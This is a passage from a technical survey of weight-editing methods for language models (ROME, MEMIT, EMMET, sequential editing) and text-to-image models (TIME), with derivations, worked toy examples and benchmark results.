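$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The numerator is the residual, the wanted memory value minus the value the old matrix returns. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that the new output equals the wanted value exactly.

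The update has rank one because there is one constraint, whose derivative is a single outer product, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ cannot add independent directions. With $E$ constraints there are $E$ outer products, so the update has rank at most $E$, as *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli, 2024) shows. The output vector of each of Geva's units is a column of $W_{out}$. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector $\Lambda$ to every column, scaled by the unit's entry in $C^{-1}k_*$. An edit can therefore change all 6,400 units a little, whereas editing one unit would change a single column.

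The derivation assumes that training left $W$ as the best least-squares memory for its old pairs, which nobody has verified for a language model. Gupta and colleagues drop this assumption and directly minimise $\|\hat W K - W K\|^2$, the total squared change in outputs for the old memory keys. This gives the same solution, so the algebra works whether or not the layer is a memory.

To compute $C$, Meng and colleagues collected 100,000 memory keys, which are activation vectors, from Wikipedia text, using every token and not just the names of subjects. For GPT-2 XL, $C$ is 6,400 × 6,400, so it is invertible only if the sample contains at least 6,400 linearly independent vectors. $C$ can be a sum or an average, because its scale cancels between $\Lambda$ and $C^{-1}k_*$.

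### A worked example

Take a memory with two inputs and two outputs that returns its input unchanged, so $W$ is the identity matrix. Suppose it stores the memory keys $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Their key covariance is

$$C = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

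The larger entry means that the stored memory keys use the first input direction more than the second. The edit should make the memory key $k_* = (1, 1)$ return $v_* = (3, 1)$. It currently returns $(1, 1)$, so the residual is $(2, 0)$.

The row direction is $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its inner product with $k_*$ is 1.25. Hence $\Lambda = (2, 0)/1.25 = (1.6, 0)$, and the update is

$$\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T = \begin{bmatrix} 1.6 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.25 & 1 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.4 & 1.6 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

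If we ignored the stored memory keys and used the identity matrix for $C$, the update would be

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Both updates return exactly $(3, 1)$ for $k_*$. They differ in what they do to the two stored memory keys:

| Memory key | Output before | After the edit with $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ | After the edit with $C$ = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, edited | $(1, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ | $(3, 1)$ |
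| $(2, 0)$, stored | $(2, 0)$ | $(2.8, 0)$ | $(4, 0)$ |
| $(0, 1)$, stored | $(0, 1)$ | $(1.6, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Total squared change for stored keys | – | 3.2 | 5 |

Some damage is unavoidable here, because $(1, 1)$ is a combination of the two stored memory keys and its output cannot change unless at least one of theirs does. Write the first row of the update as $(a, b)$. The edit needs $a + b = 2$, and the total squared change for the stored memory keys is $4a^2 + b^2$. A change in the first direction adds four times as much to this total as an equal change in the second, so the solve limits the damage by putting most of the change in the second, with $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1.6$. In general, $C^{-1}$ concentrates the change in input directions that other memory keys rarely use.

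The outputs for memory keys that do use those directions change more. For example, the output for $(0, 1)$ changes by 1.6 with the covariance and by 1 without it. The solve minimises the total error over all memory keys, so it can increase the error on a rare key to reduce the error on common ones.

### A mismatch in the released code

The formula needs the same memory key throughout. The code that Meng and colleagues released used two, as Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) found in *Rebuilding ROME*. In some places it had the average over prefixes, $k_*$, and in others the memory key of the bare prompt without any prefix, $k_o$:

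$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = (v_* - W k_o)\,\frac{k_*^T C^{-1}}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_o}$$

The correct denominator, $k_*^T C^{-1} k_*$, is always positive, but the mixed one can be close to zero when the two memory keys differ, which makes the update very large. In the worked example, a bare memory key of $(1, -0.2)$ would give a denominator of 0.05 instead of 1.25.

The difference was harmless for most facts, but for a few, a single edit ruined the model, making it repeat one word endlessly. A version called r-ROME, which uses the averaged memory key everywhere, prevented these collapses. It barely changed the scores for single edits to GPT-2 XL, but when Gupta and colleagues applied 5,000 edits one after another to GPT-J, efficacy was 97.9% with r-ROME and 62.4% with the original code.

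Averaging over prefixes can itself make edits fail. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) traced the collapses to the same mismatch. It also found that using the averaged memory key consistently left many of the problem facts unedited, because the test prompts had no prefix and their memory keys for these facts were far from the average. Adding a prefix to the test prompts raised efficacy on these facts to 100% for GPT-2 XL, but success on reworded prompts was only 17%, compared with 42% for ordinary facts.

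### Results on CounterFact

Existing tests were too easy, so Meng and colleagues built CounterFact from false facts to which the model initially assigns a low probability. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It comes with two rewordings and ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber. The researchers chose these neighbours because their internal representations lie close to the subject's, which makes a linear edit most likely to disturb them.

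Meng and colleagues compared ROME with several alternatives on 7,500 records. Fine-tuning adjusted $W_{out}$ in one layer by gradient descent, and a constrained version kept every weight within 0.0005 of its original value. Knowledge Neurons selects at most about ten hidden units and changes their weights. Knowledge Editor and MEND each train a second network to predict the weight changes for an edit, and Meng and colleagues also trained versions of both on CounterFact records. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three.

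| Method (GPT-2 XL) | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Knowledge Neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 | 35.6 |
| Knowledge Editor | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | 52.2 |
| Knowledge Editor, trained on CounterFact | 99.9 | 95.8 | 6.9 | 18.1 |
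| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| MEND, trained on CounterFact | 100.0 | 97.0 | 5.5 | 14.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Nearly every method could make the model repeat the new fact. After constrained fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer for only about half of the rewordings. The networks trained on CounterFact handled rewordings well, but they also made the model give the new answer for almost all the neighbouring subjects. ROME was the only method that did well on all three measures, and its neighbourhood score was 2.7 points below that of the unedited model.

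Of these methods, Knowledge Neurons is closest to the unit-by-unit view, and it hardly changed the model's answers. This doesn't settle which view is right, because the method also sets its new outputs differently, by adding scaled word embeddings instead of searching for a memory value.

Meng and colleagues tried ROME edits at every combination of layer and token, and the edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, as causal tracing had suggested. They also fine-tuned the attention matrices of a late layer, where tracing had found a strong effect at the end of the prompt. The model then repeated the new fact on the original prompt but did not apply it to other prompts. After an edit to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model with edited attention wrote that the tower stood opposite the Eiffel Tower, while the ROME-edited model put it opposite St. Peter's Basilica.

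Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a problem that did not show up in the automatic scores.

An edited fact can be much stronger than one the model learned in training. On the edit prompt, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by 97.9 percentage points on average, while GPT-2 XL gave the correct object a probability of only 27.0% for the known facts in the tracing experiment. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, found that the edit also stands out in the weights. They split the edited matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. In GPT-2 XL, the largest piece had almost the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Removing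 the 11 largest pieces restored the model's original next word for 94.5% of the edits. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and removing pieces recovered at most 80% of the original answers. So at least in GPT-2 XL, the inserted association is much stronger than the components that training produced.

ROME also scores well on other models. With the corrected code, Gupta and colleagues measured 100% efficacy, 96.7% paraphrase success and 80.8% neighbourhood success on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to three different matrices in Mamba and got high scores with each over a range of early and middle layers.

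### Limits

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not as a practical way to update them. It edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. The model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. This fits how ROME chooses its memory key, which comes from the subject's name.

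Meng and colleagues tested only facts about named things, not logical, spatial or numerical knowledge. They warned that an edited model generates plausible but made-up details around the new fact. After they edited GPT-2 XL to describe the physicist Pierre Curie as a doctor, it generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine.

CounterFact's lenient scoring probably overstates how well an edit works in ordinary use. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes QAEdit, a later test set of natural questions that the model answers freely, and reports that edits can succeed on their own prompts but do worse on QAEdit.

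## Editing thousands of facts at once: MEMIT and the doubts that followed, 2022 to 2026

ROME rewrites one fact at a time. Meng and colleagues ran it repeatedly on GPT-J to rewrite multiple facts from CounterFact. It worked well for up to 10 facts, but its scores were already falling at 32. MEMIT instead computes a single weight change for the whole list of facts, but the matrix is no longer guaranteed to return each new memory value exactly.

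### One solve for many edits

The starting assumption is the same as in ROME. The unedited matrix $W_0$ is the least-squares memory for the old pairs, so it satisfies the normal equations $W_0K_0K_0^T = V_0K_0^T$, where $K_0$ holds the old memory keys and $V_0$ the old memory values. Put the $u$ new memory keys side by side as $K_1$ and the new memory values as $V_1$. MEMIT adds them to the same least-squares problem:

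$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \; \|WK_0 - V_0\|^2 + \|WK_1 - V_1\|^2$$

Old and new pairs now form one longer list, and the normal equations hold for the joined matrices:

$$W_1\,[K_0\;\,K_1]\,[K_0\;\,K_1]^T = [V_0\;\,V_1]\,[K_0\;\,K_1]^T$$

Write $W_1 = W_0 + \Delta$ and multiply out the blocks:

$$(W_0 + \Delta)(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = V_0K_0^T + V_1K_1^T$$

Subtracting the old normal equations removes $W_0K_0K_0^T$ on the left and $V_0K_0^T$ on the right, which leaves

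$$\Delta\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T) = (V_1 - W_0K_1)K_1^T$$

With $C_0 = K_0K_0^T$ and the residuals $R = V_1 - W_0K_1$, one column for each edit, the solution is

$$\Delta = R\,K_1^T\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The old memory values have dropped out, which is fortunate because nobody can list them. The old memory keys matter only through $C_0$.

Since $K_1^T$ has $u$ rows, one for each edit, the rank of $\Delta$ is at most $u$. The edited matrix in GPT-J has 4,096 rows and 16,384 columns, so the rank also cannot exceed 4,096, however many edits are made. The memory keys have 16,384 dimensions, so 10,000 of them can still be linearly independent. If they are, one layer could in principle return 10,000 new memory values exactly.

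To get $C_0$, Meng and colleagues assume that the old memory keys resemble a random sample of the layer's inputs. As for ROME, they average $kk^T$ over activations from Wikipedia text, but they then multiply the average by a constant:

$$C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]$$

A sum over $n$ memory keys is $n$ times their average, so $\lambda$ amounts to a guess at how many old pairs the layer holds. Meng and colleagues use 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. The scale of the covariance cancels out in ROME, but in MEMIT it determines the weight given to changes in the old outputs relative to errors on the new ones.

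### What the penalty gives up

Return to the toy memory from the ROME example. $W_0$ is the identity matrix, $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, and the edit should make the memory key $(1, 1)$ return $(3, 1)$ instead of $(1, 1)$. The residual is $(2, 0)$, and MEMIT's formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0.22 & 0.89 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

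The edited matrix returns $(2.11, 1)$, so the output has moved by 1.11 of the wanted 2, or 56%. ROME's update moved it by the full 2.

For a single edit, MEMIT's update is ROME's update multiplied by a number below one:

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = \frac{s}{1+s}\,\Delta_{\text{ROME}}, \qquad s = k_*^T C_0^{-1} k_*$$

In the example $s = 1.25$, so MEMIT's update points in the same direction as the other but is only $1.25/2.25$, or 56%, as long. It lowers the total squared change for the two stored memory keys from 3.2 to 0.99 but leaves a squared error of 0.79 on the new pair. These add up to 1.78, the smallest sum any matrix can achieve.

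The fraction depends on $\lambda$ and on the memory key. Making $C_0$ ten times larger would cut it from 56% to 11%. The fraction approaches one when the memory key uses directions that the old keys rarely use. For GPT-J, the average of $k^T\,\mathbb{E}[kk^T]^{-1}k$ over the sample equals the dimension of $k$, 16,384. Dividing by $\lambda = 15{,}000$ gives an $s$ of about 1.1, so a single edit to one layer at a typical memory key would also write only about half of the wanted change. Memory keys for the names of particular people and places are probably less typical, which would raise the fraction.

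Raising $\lambda$ therefore protects the old outputs and weakens the edits. Meng and colleagues found the best overall score near $\lambda = 10^4$ on GPT-J. Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, repeated the search on Llama-3-8B, writing 1,024 CounterFact facts into one layer in a single batch:

| $\lambda$ | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
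| 10,000 | 93.5 | 89.0 | 53.0 |
| 50,000 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 73.2 |
| 100,000 | 88.0 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 87.6 |

At the largest value, most of the edits fail. The smallest value is also worse than the second on all three scores, including efficacy. With too little weight on the old outputs, the batch seems to do enough damage to erase even some of the new facts.

### Spreading the change over several layers

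Besides solving for many facts at once, MEMIT divides the change among several layers. Meng and colleagues repeated causal tracing on GPT-J with 501 facts, again freezing the feed-forward outputs at the last subject token to find the layers where they mattered. Freezing them had a large effect up to layer 8, so MEMIT edits layers 3 to 8 together.

For each fact, MEMIT first searches for a new running state $z_i$ at the last subject token after the final edited layer, $L$, whereas ROME searches for a new output of one feed-forward block. Gradient descent takes 25 steps towards a $z_i$ that makes the model give the new object after several random prefixes. Meng and colleagues cap the length of the change at three-quarters of the length of the original state $h_i^L$.

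Each layer $l$ then receives a share of the gap as its residual:

$$r_i^l = \frac{z_i - h_i^L}{L - l + 1}$$

Layer 3 should write one-sixth of the gap, layer 4 one-fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which should write all the rest. If each layer wrote its full share, the six contributions would be equal.

Editing layer 3 changes the running state that enters layer 4, and so changes the memory keys there. MEMIT therefore edits the layers from lowest to highest and runs the model again after each edit to collect new memory keys and a new $h_i^L$. This also lets later layers make up for what earlier ones left out. If each of the six layers wrote only 56% of its share of the remaining gap, as in the toy example, and the later blocks did not otherwise react, the six layers together would still close 82% of the original gap.

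Meng and colleagues spread the edits across layers because earlier work had found that models stay more robust when their weights change less. In their own tests on GPT-J, editing more layers raised efficacy, paraphrase success and specificity, while editing late feed-forward layers or attention did considerably worse.

### Ten thousand edits

The largest test involved writing 10,000 facts into GPT-J. The zsRE facts are true, so the unedited model already answers about a quarter of the questions correctly. Specificity on zsRE is the share of unrelated questions the model answers correctly.

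| Method | zsRE efficacy | zsRE paraphrase | zsRE specificity | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact paraphrase | CounterFact neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited GPT-J | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.0 | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 69.6 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| MEND | 19.4 | 18.6 | 22.4 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 21.0 | 19.6 | 0.9 | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
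| MEMIT | 96.7 | 89.7 | 26.6 | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |

MEMIT's specificity on zsRE was low, at 26.6%, but almost the same as the unedited model's. On CounterFact, whose neighbourhood prompts are closer to the edited facts, specificity fell by about ten points after the batch of edits. After 10,000 ROME edits, the model answered almost no unrelated zsRE questions correctly, and its CounterFact scores near 50% mean that it chose between the two candidate answers roughly at random. MEND left the model almost unchanged. Fine-tuning taught the model the new facts but severely damaged its writing, with fluency falling from 622 to 294.

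The comparison is somewhat unfair to ROME. Part of ROME's collapse probably came from the mismatched memory keys in its released code, since the corrected version, r-ROME, held up far better under thousands of successive edits. MEMIT also edited six layers, while ROME edited one. With few edits, ROME generalised slightly better to reworded prompts, which Meng and colleagues attribute to its exact constraint.

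MEMIT took 6.5 hours to compute the 10,000 targets one after another and 0.9 hours for the batch solves, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME. In a more practical trial, Meng and colleagues wrote the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J. Every edit worked on its own prompt, and 94% also worked on reworded prompts.

### One objective, two ways of solving it

Gupta and colleagues later separated the parts of MEMIT that Meng and colleagues had introduced together. They wrote both methods as attempts to do the same two things, which they call preservation and memorisation:

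$$\text{ROME:}\quad \min_{W}\|WK_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 \;\text{ subject to }\; Wk_* = v_*$$

$$\text{MEMIT:}\quad \min_{W}\;\lambda\|WK_0 - W_0K_0\|^2 + \|WK_1 - V_1\|^2$$

Here $K_0$ is scaled so that $K_0K_0^T$ is the average covariance. Spreading the change over layers is a separate step that works with either solve. To compare the solves alone, Gupta and colleagues made single edits to a single layer. On GPT-2 XL, paraphrase success was 97.9% for both methods, and neighbourhood success was 75.3% for ROME and 75.2% for MEMIT. On Llama-2, the weaker constraint had a small effect, with MEMIT's paraphrase success five points below ROME's.

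If the objective is the same, the exact constraint should work for a batch too. Gupta and colleagues derived that version and named it EMMET. It requires $\Delta K_1 = R$, and the Lagrange multipliers now form a matrix $\Lambda$ with one column for each edit. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Delta C_0 = \Lambda K_1^T$, hence $\Delta = \Lambda K_1^T C_0^{-1}$. Putting this into the constraint determines $\Lambda$:

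$$\Delta = R\,D^{-1}K_1^T C_0^{-1}, \qquad D = K_1^T C_0^{-1} K_1$$

With one edit, $D$ is the number in ROME's denominator, and the formula reduces to ROME's. With many edits, the inverse of $D$ exists only if the new memory keys are linearly independent. If some are nearly dependent, the inverse exists but magnifies small errors. Gupta and colleagues found that this happened often, and replaced $D$ with $D + \alpha I$, where $\alpha = 0.1$ and $I$ is the identity matrix.

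That small repair turns EMMET back into MEMIT. An identity that Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, use for a related proof shows why:

$$K_1^T(\lambda C + K_1K_1^T)^{-1} = (K_1^TC^{-1}K_1 + \lambda I)^{-1}K_1^TC^{-1}$$

Multiplying both sides by $R$ gives MEMIT's update on the left and EMMET's, with $\alpha = \lambda$, on the right, provided that both use the same covariance $C$. In the toy example, $D = 1.25$, and adding 1 gives the 2.25 in MEMIT's fraction. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the penalised solution approaches the exact one. Gupta and colleagues report that EMMET performs much like MEMIT for batches of up to 10,000, as this algebra would predict.

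Still, the choice of $\lambda$ matters for large batches. Yoon and colleagues ran EMMET without the stabilising term on their 1,024 facts and measured 94.1% efficacy and 53.5% neighbourhood success, while MEMIT with $\lambda = 50{,}000$ reached 97.7% and 73.2%. Forcing the edited layer to return every new memory value exactly disturbed neighbouring facts far more and did not make the edits more successful in the model's final output.

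A single layer also holds fewer edits in practice than in theory. Gupta and colleagues found that MEMIT confined to one layer worked for batches of up to 1,024 edits in GPT-2 XL, 256 in Llama-2 and 4,096 in GPT-J. For larger batches, spreading the edits across layers helped the two GPT models but not Llama-2. The group also found that GPT-J is easier to edit than other models, so the main MEMIT experiments, which used GPT-J, make the method look better than tests on other models would.

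### Edits that arrive one after another

Facts change at different times, so an editor often has to add edits to a model that already contains some. Rerunning MEMIT for each new fact reuses the same $C_0$, which covers only the memory keys from pretraining, so the solve does not protect earlier edits.

The toy memory shows the effect. After the first edit, suppose a second one should make the memory key $(1, -1)$, which the original matrix returns unchanged, return $(3, -1)$. Both edits aim to raise the first number of the output by 2:

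| | Rise at $(1, 1)$ | Rise at $(1, -1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| After the first edit | 1.11 | −0.67 |
| After the second edit, $C_0$ unchanged | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| After the second edit, first memory key added to $C_0$ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Both edits in one batch | 0.67 | 0.67 |

With $C_0$ unchanged, the second edit wipes out most of the first. Adding the first memory key to the covariance gives exactly the batch result, and Liu and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of edits. Let $A_j$ be $C_0$ plus the outer products $k_ik_i^T$ of the first $j$ edits, and let $r_i$ be the residual of edit $i$ on the original matrix. The batch solution after $j$ edits satisfies $\Delta_jA_j = \sum_{i \le j} r_ik_i^T$. Adding edit $j+1$ and using $A_j = A_{j+1} - k_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T$ gives

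$$\Delta_{j+1}A_{j+1} = \Delta_jA_j + r_{j+1}k_{j+1}^T = \Delta_jA_{j+1} + (r_{j+1} - \Delta_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^T$$

and multiplying by $A_{j+1}^{-1}$ yields the update

$$W_{j+1} = W_j + (v_{j+1} - W_jk_{j+1})\,k_{j+1}^TA_{j+1}^{-1}$$

The method therefore needs only the current weights, the original weights and the running matrix $A_j$, not a list of past edits. Statisticians call this update recursive least squares. *Consecutive Batch Model Editing with Hook Layers* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2024) had already derived it for successive batches, measuring the residual on the current weights and accumulating the covariance over all past edits.

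The equivalence holds only if the memory keys and target values come from the original model and stay fixed, and if either one layer receives all the edits or each edited layer has its own independent objective. The full MEMIT algorithm does not meet these conditions, because each layer's memory keys depend on the edits to the layers below it. Rounding errors can also build up over thousands of updates.

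Damage from repeated edits was a central topic of research in 2025 and 2026. Liu and colleagues report that methods that ignore earlier edits typically fail after a few hundred. In 2025 several groups added the memory keys of earlier edits to the solve. AlphaEdit does this and also restricts each change to a null space. Including the earlier keys kept models usable for thousands of edits, but not indefinitely. In one run of MEMIT with this addition, the weights grew dramatically at around 6,000 edits, and the model's accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences fell sharply. Liu and colleagues show that the worst-case size of the weights grows in proportion to the number of edits when the solve ignores earlier ones, grows logarithmically when it includes their memory keys, and stays below a fixed bound with the batch-equivalent update. With that update, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B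 still produced 91.3% of the new facts after 10,000 single edits, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 70.5%, compared with 72.5% after the first 1,000. The edits transferred less well to reworded prompts, of which 54.4% gave the new answer after 1,000 edits and 49.0% after 10,000.

Batches can also be too large. Yoon and colleagues wrote 4,096 facts into Llama-3-8B in batches of different sizes and got the best overall results from four batches of 1,024. A single batch of 4,096 did worst on most measures, although it disturbed neighbouring facts less. They had tuned $\lambda$ on batches of 1,024, which may have favoured that size.

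Another approach leaves the network's ordinary weights unchanged. Some recent models, including DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, contain a table of learned vectors that they look up by short sequences of tokens. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edit only that table, using a least-squares solve that penalises changes more heavily for entries that many texts use. They report 99.5% efficacy and 97.0% paraphrase success on CounterFact, with neighbourhood success falling only from 86.8% to 85.2%. The model's designers chose the table's keys, so researchers don't have to infer them as they do in a feed-forward layer.

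### Does causal tracing find the layer to edit?

ROME and MEMIT both choose their layers from causal tracing averaged over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing also works for individual facts. If tracing shows where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should succeed more often for facts that tracing links strongly to that layer.

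They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Many of these traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. For each fact they made ROME edits at nine different layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}[o_*] - P[o_*]}{1 - P[o_*]}$$

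At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. Hase and colleagues then fitted regressions and found that the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and both together 94.8%.

These figures are hard to interpret because almost every edit succeeded, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so the failures at the last layer must account for much of the explanatory power of the choice of layer. This ceiling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Hase and colleagues found the same lack of relationship between tracing and edit success with other editing methods, measures, models and datasets.

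They also changed the task to resemble tracing more closely. In one variant, the edit had to make the model give the correct object when noise had corrupted the subject, which is what restoring a clean vector does in a tracing run. Tracing predicted success in this variant to some degree, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

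Meng and colleagues' average results are compatible with this finding. Late layers can be worse places to edit overall even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help choose the layer at which to edit it. But the finding undermines the common inference that a successful edit confirms where the model stored the fact, because ROME could overwrite a fact at layer 6 even when tracing placed it elsewhere.

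Yoon and colleagues took the result as a reason to choose the layer by trial. They made 1,000 separate edits at each layer of Llama-3-8B and got the best overall score at layer 1, the second of 32. Layer 1 was also best in Llama-2, although earlier work had recommended layer 5. A poor choice of layer may make edits much less effective. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, applied MEMIT to layers 16 to 20 of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and measured only 5.2% efficacy on English CounterFact prompts, against the 97.7% that Yoon and colleagues reached in layer 1. The two experiments also differ in other ways, which may explain some of the gap. Verma and colleagues describe the edited layer as where these methods write, which need not be where the model stores the fact.

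## From facts to pictures: the first edits of text-to-image models, 2023

Stable Diffusion's U-Net receives text only through the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ of its cross-attention layers. To change how the model responds to a prompt, researchers edited these matrices in every layer instead of using causal tracing to choose a single layer.

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues had found some evidence for this choice in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2022), while working on ways to teach a generator a new object from a few photographs, a task called personalisation. They fine-tuned a whole U-Net on pictures of a moongate, a circular gate, and measured how much each layer's weights changed relative to their size. The cross-attention layers hold only about 5% of the parameters, but their weights changed much more than the rest. Fine-tuning only $W_K$ and $W_V$, together with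 a new word for the object, worked about as well as fine-tuning everything.

The same paper contains an early least-squares edit of these matrices. Kumari and colleagues merge copies of the model fine-tuned on different objects, such as a dog and a chair, so that both objects can appear in one picture. The merge takes about two seconds and produces a single pair of matrices for each layer. For the words that describe each object, the merged matrices must return exactly what that object's own copy returns, while the outputs for about 1,000 random captions should change as little as possible. The solution is the formula that Gupta and colleagues later derived for language models, in 2024, under the name EMMET. Here the new memory keys are the text embeddings for the objects, and the key covariance is computed from the random captions. On five pairs of objects, the merged models matched their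 prompts as well as models trained on both objects together (a CLIP similarity of 0.800 against 0.801), but their pictures resembled the photographs slightly less (0.695 against 0.706).

### TIME: copying the outputs of another prompt

The target outputs in that calculation come from fine-tuning on photographs. TIME, which Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov released in March 2023, needs only two prompts. The source prompt leaves a detail open, as in "a pack of roses", and the destination prompt specifies it, as in "a pack of blue roses". Stable Diffusion can already draw blue roses on request. The edit makes the source prompt give the outputs that the destination prompt gave before the edit.

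TIME pairs each token of the source prompt with the same token in the destination prompt, so "roses" is paired with "roses". It discards the embedding of "blue", which has no match in the source prompt. The colour still affects the edit because "blue" comes before "roses", and the text encoder has mixed its meaning into the embedding of "roses".

The encoder reads from left to right, so "blue" cannot affect the words before it. The embeddings of "a", "pack" and "of" are the same in both prompts, so for these tokens the edit aims only to preserve the matrix's old outputs. It aims to change the outputs for "roses" and the tokens after it. As *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) explains, TIME also edits the padding that fills the unused positions after the prompt. Padding comes last, so its embeddings can carry information about the whole prompt.

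Let $c_i$ be the source embedding of token $i$ and $c_i^*$ its partner in the destination prompt. The memory value for the key projection is the old matrix's output for that partner, $k_i^* = W_K c_i^*$. The new matrix $W'_K$ minimises

$$\sum_i \|W'_K c_i - k_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W'_K - W_K\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries in a matrix. The first term is the error on the new associations, and the second keeps the weights close to their old values. TIME solves the same problem for $W_V$, with $v_i^* = W_V c_i^*$.

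Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sum_i (W'_K c_i - k_i^*)\,c_i^T + \lambda\,(W'_K - W_K) = 0$$

and collecting the terms that contain $W'_K$ gives the solution:

$$W'_K = \Big(\lambda W_K + \sum_i k_i^* c_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse always exists, because adding $\lambda I$ to a sum of outer products $c_ic_i^T$ makes every eigenvalue at least $\lambda$. Subtracting $W_K$ shows how close the method is to MEMIT:

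$$\Delta = \sum_i (k_i^* - W_K c_i)\,c_i^T\,\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's update, with $\lambda I$ where MEMIT has the key covariance $C_0$.

Because the memory values are themselves outputs of the old matrix, the solution simplifies further. Substituting $k_i^* = W_K c_i^*$ gives

$$W'_K = W_K M, \qquad M = \Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i^* c_i^T\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

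The matrix $M$ depends only on the text embeddings and $\lambda$, so it is the same for $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all 16 layers. Editing the 32 matrices therefore has the same effect as leaving the U-Net unchanged and multiplying every text embedding by $M$ before the U-Net receives it. $M$ maps the embedding of "roses" in the source prompt close to its embedding in the destination prompt. This calculation would be the same whatever associations $W_K$ and $W_V$ held, so a successful TIME edit is little evidence of whether these matrices work as memories.

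### What changed on the way from ROME to TIME

Orgad and colleagues cite ROME, MEMIT and the 2020 paper on rewriting GANs, but most steps of their method are different.

| Step | ROME | MEMIT | TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory key | Activations at the subject's last token | Activations at the subject's last token | Text embedding of every token in the source prompt |
| Memory value | Found by gradient descent | Found by gradient descent | Copied from the destination prompt |
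| Edited weights | $W_{out}$ in one block, chosen with causal tracing | $W_{out}$ in several blocks, chosen with causal tracing | $W_K$ and $W_V$ in all 16 cross-attention layers |
| Solve | Equality-constrained | Penalised | Penalised |
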